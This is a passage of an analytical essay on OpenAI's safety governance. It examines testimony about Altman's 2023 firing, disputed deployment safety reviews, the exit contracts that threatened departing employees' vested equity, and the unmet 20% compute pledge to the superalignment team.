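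Microsoft could reply that a small test is not a release, and that the launch of GPT-4 in Bing in early 2023 did get a review. Shaw said that "a predecessor" to the DSB had approved that launch, which is a little hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the joint process dated from 2021. If the procedure was still taking shape in 2022, the employees who ran the test may not have known they needed approval. That would excuse them more than it would excuse the written description of the process, in which Microsoft promised a review before "downstream deployment". That phrase would naturally cover putting OpenAI's model into Bing.

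It is less clear what Altman did wrong. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's account, Altman and Brockman did not mention the breach during a six-hour board meeting, and one independent director learned of it only in a hallway conversation afterwards. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting by a blogger who follows the industry, says that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. That goes further than the evidence. Microsoft has admitted running the test, and Hagey reports that Altman did not mention it to the board, but neither fact shows that he knew about it beforehand. His silence during a long meeting also does not prove that he decided to hide anything.

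### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, early in November 2023. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

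After speaking with Altman, Murati went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel (TechYes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, the head lawyer denied saying any such thing. Murati is therefore a firsthand witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Kwon had told Altman, and any innocent explanation would have to lie in that conversation. A lawyer might say, for example, that no contract required a review of a modest update, and a chief executive in a hurry might take this to mean that OpenAI need not do one. Nothing shows that this happened, but Murati was asked about her own understanding, so her answer could not rule it out.

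Murati's interests are mixed, which helps her credibility. She left OpenAI in late 2024 and now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she also did more than almost anyone to get Altman reinstated, and in June 2026 she said that the company would probably have fallen apart without him, which she would be unlikely to say if she wanted to ruin him. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She complained that he made it harder for her to do her job, and the argument over the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was one example.

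The safeguard may well have worked. AI Directory reports that Murati made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB anyway. If she did, the public was never exposed to an unreviewed model, and the dispute is about whether Altman misled a colleague to avoid a review. Mowshowitz thinks the alleged lie was unacceptable but did not think skipping the review of this model would have been crazy.

### Sutskever's memo

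Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who worked full time at OpenAI as a scientist, and he supplied the written case against Altman. Lawyers questioned him about it in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. It is the most useful document about the firing, mainly because OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, made him go through his evidence page by page.

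Some weeks or months before the firing (Sutskever could not recall the date), one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo. In its opening line he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". Asked what he thought the directors should do, he answered "Termination". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

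So the firing was not a reaction to sudden alarm about a dangerous model. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which his lawyers had but had not given to Musk's side.

Sutskever testified that he had been "pretty careful" in preparing the memo, but most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had supplied all the screenshots in the section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and Sutskever had not talked to Kwon. When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he didn't know. She asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, and he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had thought he knew at the time, from secondhand knowledge.

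Eddy found the same weakness elsewhere in the memo. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He had also written, on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and had not asked Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. In the memo he had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but as far as he knew, nobody had discussed following this up.

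When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he still thought secondhand knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation". At the trial on 11 May 2026, he again confirmed that he had written the memo, including its charge of lying.

The deposition does, however, weaken the memo as evidence about the DSB, because the memo's account of GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati. Mowshowitz suspects that she was also a source for Hagey. Murati is a good witness, but she may be the only one behind Hagey's reporting, Sutskever's memo and her own testimony.

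Sutskever knew some things directly. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had never said. Mowshowitz considers this the most serious lie, since a chief executive who misleads directors about one another can choose who oversees him. Neither incident was about a safety review, though the dispute over Toner's seat began with an article in which she criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic.

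He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Murati testified that she thought they had not followed a process that could be trusted.

Sutskever has a large financial interest in the company he was testifying about. He held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He still had a stake in October 2025 and said its value had increased since he left, but his lawyer told him not to reveal the amount. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he did not know who else would be. He also has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024.

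If the money influenced him, it should have made him kinder to OpenAI. That makes his confirmation of the memo's central charge more believable, but it also calls for a closer look at the passages where he doubted his own evidence. Those passages are credible because admitting where the screenshots came from and whom he had failed to call did nothing for his reputation. He said that on the weekend after the firing he had not been worried about losing his equity, and that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

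### The directors and the chief executive

The jury saw video depositions from Toner and McCauley in the same week as Murati's, and both gave much the same reasons as Sutskever. Toner said the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that, by Toner's account, the process began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

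McCauley had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. She also said that others in the company had started to copy it, creating "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026).

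The clearest example of an uninformed board is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it. Zilis is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her, so she is hardly neutral, but she and Toner agree on this point.

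Less than three months after that launch, OpenAI publicly cited the nonprofit's control as a safeguard. Altman also liked to say it was important that the board could fire him. The board did have that legal power, and used it in November 2023, but in practice the directors could not override decisions they learned about from Twitter. Of all the gaps between private and public views in this episode, this one has the most firsthand witnesses, and it concerns whether a safeguard OpenAI had advertised was adequate.

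Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to show that Toner was partial to Anthropic. She brought out that Toner had once been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever thought Toner's article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. He also recalled her as the director most in favour of the merger with Anthropic. This evidence makes it more likely that Toner judged Altman harshly, but it has little bearing on how many features the DSB had approved or how she heard about ChatGPT.

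Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo, Musk's lawyer, first asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He told the jury he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) adds that Molo also pressed him on OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has a stake, such as the fusion company Helion. In these answers, Altman neither conceded nor rebutted the specific charges about the three features, the India test or the legal department.

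### An expert's conditional opinion

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards are supposed to behave. Molo described facts that he expected to prove, and Schizer gave his opinion on the assumption that they were true. One assumption was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission.

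Newspaper readers could easily mistake Schizer's assumption for an expert finding that Altman skipped a safety review. Murati's testimony supports the part about a false statement, but the part about a missing review is wrong if she also put the model through the DSB. The assumption matters more than the fact that this was Schizer's first time as an expert witness, or that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by his own estimate. The jury never had to consider the assumption because it decided only that Musk had sued too late.

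Schizer's reasoning still applies to whatever part of the story is true. If a chief executive falsely tells a director who cannot test a model that somebody else has tested it, the director loses the main protection available, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Was the firing about safety?

OpenAI's summary and the testimony mostly agree on the motive for the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave dishonesty, resistance to oversight and bad management as their reasons, and they do not seem to have cited any model as too dangerous to release. Murati's complaints were about management. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI catastrophe, argues that the story of a safety faction trying to destroy OpenAI was false and spread largely by Altman's allies. He had a reason to want this to be true, because people who share his worries were being blamed, but the transcript of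 Sutskever's deposition supports him. Most of the parts of the memo that Eddy asked Sutskever about concerned office politics.

Yet the alleged dishonesty was often about safety reviews. Three of the nine key facts Mowshowitz lists from Hagey's account are the disputes over the DSB. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary would learn that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that product safety had not been the concern, but not that the directors believed he had misinformed them about which features had passed a safety review, or that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public without one. The summary can be accurate about why the directors acted and still omit what an outsider would most want to know.

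Honesty also mattered so much to these directors partly because of safety. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to TBPN Digest, the directors had been deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add to the board, with Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocking candidates others wanted.

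During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's remark makes sense only if she thought the mission mattered more than the company, which is what the Charter implies. It does not show that she thought OpenAI's models at the time were about to hurt anyone.

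The directors and executives were arguing about whether a review had taken place and who had told the truth about it. Both sides could have held the same view of the odds of extinction, so the dispute reveals a gap between private and public accounts of safeguards rather than a hidden estimate of how dangerous AI is. The evidence for the India test is about as good as outsiders can get, since Microsoft confirmed it. The evidence for the three features comes from one well-placed director and the reporter who wrote up the story, and the evidence for GPT-4 Turbo comes from one well-placed executive.

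WilmerHale's lawyers could have settled much of this, because they interviewed Sutskever and would have had access to people such as Kwon whom he never asked. Sutskever said that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the investigation, but that he was too far removed from it to judge its integrity. Zilis testified that her greatest worry was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

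## OpenAI's exit contracts and the threat to vested equity

WilmerHale's lawyers could question people inside OpenAI in private, but everyone else had to rely on what current and former employees were willing to say. When OpenAI published its summary of the investigation in March 2024, many former employees had signed contracts promising not to criticise the company and to keep the terms secret. Outsiders therefore had no reason to suspect that a contract was keeping former employees quiet.

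### How the contract worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company called Aestas, whose value rose and fell with OpenAI's. The units vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. Employees of technology companies generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned, and at OpenAI it could be worth far more than their salaries.

An employee who resigned received a short letter and a contract called a general release. In a 2024 copy of the letter, with the name and dates blacked out, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the resignation, asked for the office key card back, and told the employee "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units.

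A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI's release included that promise, but the employee also agreed, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The employee also agreed to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. OpenAI offered nothing in exchange except letting the employee keep equity that had already vested.

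Defamation law already gave OpenAI a remedy for false statements that harmed its reputation. The clause therefore mattered mainly for opinions and true statements that made the company look bad, as safety warnings usually do.

Signing did not make the equity secure. If OpenAI could prove a breach, it could take back the units and claim damages and legal fees as well. The contract did have exceptions. The employee could still talk to government agencies and obey court orders, though not collect money if an agency pursued a claim on the employee's behalf. (OpenAI's restrictions on whistleblowers led to a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission later in 2024.)

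The threat rested on OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a longer document that most employees had little reason to study. Under section 7.5(c), employees who did not deliver a general release within 60 days of leaving lost all their units, effective from the day they left. OpenAI could also buy out former employees' units at fair market value at any time, and it decided who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales of staff units to outside investors. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, a former employee shut out of the tender offers might hold units worth over a million dollars with no way to turn them into cash.

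### How OpenAI enforced the deadlines

OpenAI's rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but they often had much less time because the release itself lapsed unless they signed it within seven days. Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of these documents, reported that when one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

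After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead said that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox pointed out that this would make the equity depend on a signature just as effectively, while letting OpenAI say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to enforce the contract, but a departing employee with a week to decide and most of their family's savings at stake was unlikely to risk going to court.

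### Altman's apology and the signatures

The public learned of the contract on 17 May 2024 from the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

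Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that the company had never used it, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have."

Vox published the documents four days later. Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice about GPT-4 Turbo was in dispute, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the separation letter, Kwon as general counsel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature appeared three times on the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of the members, under a power of attorney.

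Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about the provision. They are strong evidence that he should have known, since he had approved the very rule he said he was unaware of, under which departing employees lost their equity unless they signed a release. But they do not show that he read it. The rule is in Section 7.5(c), on page 51 of a dense contract. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision had been in place since 2019, so the 2023 version probably repeated older wording, which lawyers may not have pointed out to Altman.

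Section 7.5(c) requires a general release of claims, in a form acceptable to the company, but does not mention criticism. The ban on criticism appears only in the release that Lightcap signed. Altman could have read the whole Aestas agreement without learning that departing employees were promising not to criticize the company.

The signatures are much more awkward for Kwon and Lightcap because the separation letter is short, its sentence about losing the units is in plain English, and the first clause of the release is about keeping them. Kwon wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and accepted the blame for how long it had taken.

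His message suggests that OpenAI's staff had found the problem by about the middle of April, a month before Piper called. OpenAI did not say whether anyone told Altman during that month. It also did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, or whether his signature contradicted his apology.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a declaration to the court in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). According to Futurism, Markov was referring to a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, just before Vox published papers Altman had signed. OpenAI did not comment on the allegation. Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that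 a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded.

Markov's charge that Altman lied seems to rest on Altman's signature and denial, which are also consistent with him not having read what he signed. That mistake is believable, but it is still a poor excuse from someone who used to run a start-up investment firm, because the clause determined whether his employees could keep the equity they had earned.

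### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 without signing the exit contract. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he wanted to stay free to criticise it. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that the family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

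Kokotajlo was not completely free even then, because he was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining the company.

It is less clear that Kokotajlo lost the money. In a statement that Quartz also carried, OpenAI maintains that it never took vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Both accounts can be true, because he had left by 18 April and his 60 days may not have run out when OpenAI dropped the policy on 23 May. If so, he made his decision expecting to lose the equity but kept it.

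OpenAI's defence therefore doesn't address most of the harm. The contract kept people quiet by making them afraid of losing their equity, and OpenAI didn't have to cancel any units to do that. Fortune (2024) quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left a little over a year earlier and kept his units, as saying that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

### OpenAI releases its former staff

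Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the contracts at a weekly staff meeting on 22 May, the day the documents came out. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing most former employees from the ban on criticizing it and removing the ban from its standard exit papers. OpenAI told Vox, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now."

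OpenAI's promise did not limit its power to decide who could sell equity. Newsio (2024) reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, against $10 million for current staff, and that they typically sold months later. Fortune (2024) added that earlier offers had penalised people who joined competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked, which may be accurate, but price was not the main issue. In June 2024 OpenAI changed these rules so that current and former employees could take part equally, and backed away from the clause that let it buy people out at will.

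It was hard at first to tell how many people OpenAI had released. One volunteer count found that more than 500 former employees might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release in the first days. A former employee who left before OpenAI issued equity gave a partial explanation. The company had released this person from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so even saying "OpenAI released me" might have been a breach, and the former employee had to write to human resources for permission to mention it. The reporter who broke the story was still confident that the releases were widespread, because about half a dozen people she had spoken to beforehand told her that they had received one.

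OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and Sutskever's was reportedly one of these. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The public learned of his memo against Altman only through the lawsuit. His farewell message may have been sincere, but he had good reason to write something like it even if it was not.

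### What silence is worth as evidence

A made-up example shows how much a contract like this can distort the evidence. Suppose ten people leave a company and none criticises it. Suppose also that contented leavers never criticise, and that each unhappy one would speak up with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If five of the ten were unhappy, the chance that all five would stay quiet is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. An outsider who hears nothing can be almost certain that there were not five unhappy leavers.

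If a contract cuts each unhappy person's probability of speaking to 0.1, the chance that all five stay quiet is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Silence then becomes the most likely outcome, even though half the leavers were unhappy.

Silence is certain if everyone left happy, so what an outsider should conclude from it depends on how likely it would be if some had left unhappy. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking that no unhappy leavers and five unhappy leavers are equally likely. Without the contract, hearing nothing should cut their estimate of the chance of five unhappy leavers from 50% to about 0.03%. With the contract, the estimate should fall only to about 37%.

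The secrecy clause made this worse. Outsiders who do not know that a contract exists will use 0.8 where they should use 0.1, and will be almost certain that all is well on hardly any evidence. Until May 2024, nearly everyone judging OpenAI from outside did not know about the contracts.

The contract also affects what readers can infer from the people who do speak. Suppose exactly one of the ten people who left criticises the company. If unhappy people speak with probability 0.8, the best guess is that only one was unhappy, but if they speak with probability 0.1, the best guess is that nine or ten were.

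The 0.8 probability of speaking is a generous estimate. Plenty of unhappy people leave a job quietly because they want a reference or would rather get on with something else. If the probability were 0.3 without any contract, five unhappy leavers would all stay quiet about 17% of the time, so their silence would not be very reassuring even then. People also speak more readily once a colleague has done so, as Hilton did a week after Piper's first story. This makes silence from all five more likely than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

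How much the contract lowered the probability is also uncertain. Hilton's account suggests that the money mattered a great deal in getting people to sign. Another former employee who signed said that fear of financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that the clause had not seemed to cover reasonable, factual criticism. This person thought that confidentiality agreements, the labs' power to make life harder for friends who still worked there, and a wish to look like a neutral expert did more to keep researchers quiet. If that is typical, the drop was smaller than from 0.8 to 0.1, but partly because the probability was already low before the contract.

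### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

In mid-2024, soon after OpenAI's reversal, a critic alleged on an online forum that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and to keep those agreements secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

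McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on the point. A former employee replied that their agreement had not been unclear, because it had very explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence or terms. Anthropic had by then released the former employee from it. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that he was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

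Anthropic's practice was much milder than OpenAI's. Companies usually offer severance as extra money to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who refused to sign the agreement would typically lose some weeks' or months' pay they had not yet earned, rather than equity they already had. One person who left Anthropic voluntarily in mid-2023 reported that the company never offered such an agreement. Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are also common in severance templates, so a lawyer may have included them without anyone at Anthropic giving them much thought.

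The secrecy had the same effect on evidence, though for fewer people. Anthropic tells the public that it was founded to make AI go well, and some of the people it dismissed could not publicly dispute that without risking a breach of contract. It began removing the terms within days after OpenAI backed down, but explained this publicly only after somebody else raised the matter. McCandlish's first account was also too favorable to the company. He may not have known what the agreements contained. If so, Anthropic was another lab where a senior leader was mistaken about his own company's contracts.

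### Former staff since 2024

By 2025, former OpenAI employees were criticising the company much more openly. In April, 12 of them asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. They included Hilton, Kokotajlo and Markov, and according to Goldman most had worked on AI safety or policy. The judge refused, saying the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her.

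Former employees also seem to have kept the ability to sell their equity. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August 2025 that current and former staff planned to sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $86 billion in February 2024. New investment dilutes existing holdings, so a former employee's units did not necessarily gain as much value as the company did. But if the threat to vested equity had still been in force, former employees would have had far more to lose by speaking in 2025 than when Kokotajlo refused to sign.

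OpenAI's concessions of May 2024 let former employees criticize the company without, in practice, risking their vested equity, but did not loosen their confidentiality obligations. The 2024 release agreement required them to protect proprietary information, which it defined to include policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". Employees had also signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined. A former employee who calls OpenAI reckless could therefore still breach their contract by describing the meeting that convinced them of it.

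## What departing safety researchers said

Partly because of those confidentiality rules, safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI have tended to state their conclusions and give few details of the events behind them. Outsiders can do little to check a judgment like "not careful enough", but they can more easily check a complaint about computing power, because OpenAI had made a public promise about it. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem of controlling AI smarter than people. Ten months later, one of the two researchers in charge of that work left, saying that his team had struggled to get enough of it.

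### Jan Leike's complaint

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. On 17 May, the day Vox revealed the exit contracts, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power). Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to act with "gravitas" and telling them he believed they could change the culture.

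OpenAI told the rest of the team, which had about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They did not say whether his team had been short of computing power.

Leike later joined Anthropic, so he had something to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But he asked for the chips and heard the answers, which makes him a firsthand witness on this point.

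### The pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to superintelligence alignment over four years. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike posted, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Four days after Leike's resignation thread, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. They said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who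 made the decisions. (Murati had also supplied much of the evidence that Altman misled colleagues about a safety review, so the same executive could defend one safeguard and help deny resources to another.) McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Whether this broke the promise depends on how the 20% was to be counted, which one source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained to the team. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, in which case OpenAI clearly broke it. It could also have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it arriving in the fourth. The team lasted a little over ten months, so by the time it closed it was owed a little over 4% under the second interpretation and less than 2% under the third. Kahn's sources did not say what share the team actually received, so their account does not prove a breach under either of those two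 interpretations.

A schedule that left most of the compute use until late could have made sense, because OpenAI's stated plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. But if that was the schedule, it is strange that nobody told the people who were supposed to carry it out, that OpenAI turned down their small requests early on, and that it disbanded the team before the heavy compute use began.

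Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, and researchers often think they have too few chips. This complaint is stronger than most because OpenAI had put a number in writing, and every source said the team did not come near it.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said that access got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever voted against him. Another said that the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both can be true, but the timing bears on OpenAI's motive. A shortage that began in the autumn of 2023 might look like punishment, while one that began in July suggests that OpenAI announced a figure without working out where the chips would come from. The sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget, and he never returned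 to work after Altman's reinstatement.

### OpenAI restates the promise

In July 2024 several senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety. Senator Schatz's office published their letter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety" over several years. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant this for safety work across the company and that it was keeping the commitment. Altman repeated the point on X, NDTV reported.

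Kwon was partly right. OpenAI's 2023 announcement did not promise all the chips to one group. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but also said that the company expected "many teams to contribute".

His reply did widen the purpose of the pledge, though. OpenAI had promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and in the same announcement it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, the promise is easier to keep, because a company that sells a chatbot has to spend a good deal on making it safe anyway.

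The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company adds more, because it was based on what the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI has five times as much by July 2027, when the four years end, the pledge will amount to 4% of the total. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept the pledge unless it discloses how much computing power it had in 2023 and which work it counts as safety.

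In the departing researchers' statements, the clearest gap between OpenAI's words and actions on safeguards concerns the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI told the public that it had no way to control such a system and offered a specific resource to address the problem, but it was refusing that resource to the team it had set up for the job.

### The case for folding the team into research

OpenAI said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation and had not abandoned their work. Several AI safety experts told The Information that the original mistake might have been to make the team separate, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The dispute over computing power fits that view fairly well. A separate safety team has to compete for chips with the people who train the products, and it loses when its main supporter loses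 influence. Researchers who work alongside those people can test their methods on the newest models and may get computing power as part of a larger project.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman also described a "very tight feedback loop" with rigorous testing, and they put far more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Many safety researchers agree that they learn more from experiments on real models than from theory.

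OpenAI justified setting up the team in 2023 by arguing that existing methods would not scale to AI smarter than people, because they rely on people being able to supervise the AI. Testing the next model more thoroughly does not solve that problem. A researcher whose manager has a launch date will probably work on what could go wrong at that launch. The Information added that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. He and three other directors, half of the eight-person board, also sat on the new Safety and Security Committee.

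The departures that followed are better evidence than the organisation chart. Fortune (2024) reported in August that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left within a few months, and named eight of them, including John Schulman, another co-founder. More of the researchers would probably have stayed if they had thought the new arrangement was good for their work. Some may have left for better offers, since rival laboratories were competing hard for people with their skills, and Schulman, like Leike, went to Anthropic.

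OpenAI continued alignment research and later gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers created by the UK AI Security Institute. In announcing the grant, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself were uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs "significant compute", a point similar to Leike's.

OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams again in July 2026, putting them under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such merger in less than two years.

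### Sutskever's farewell

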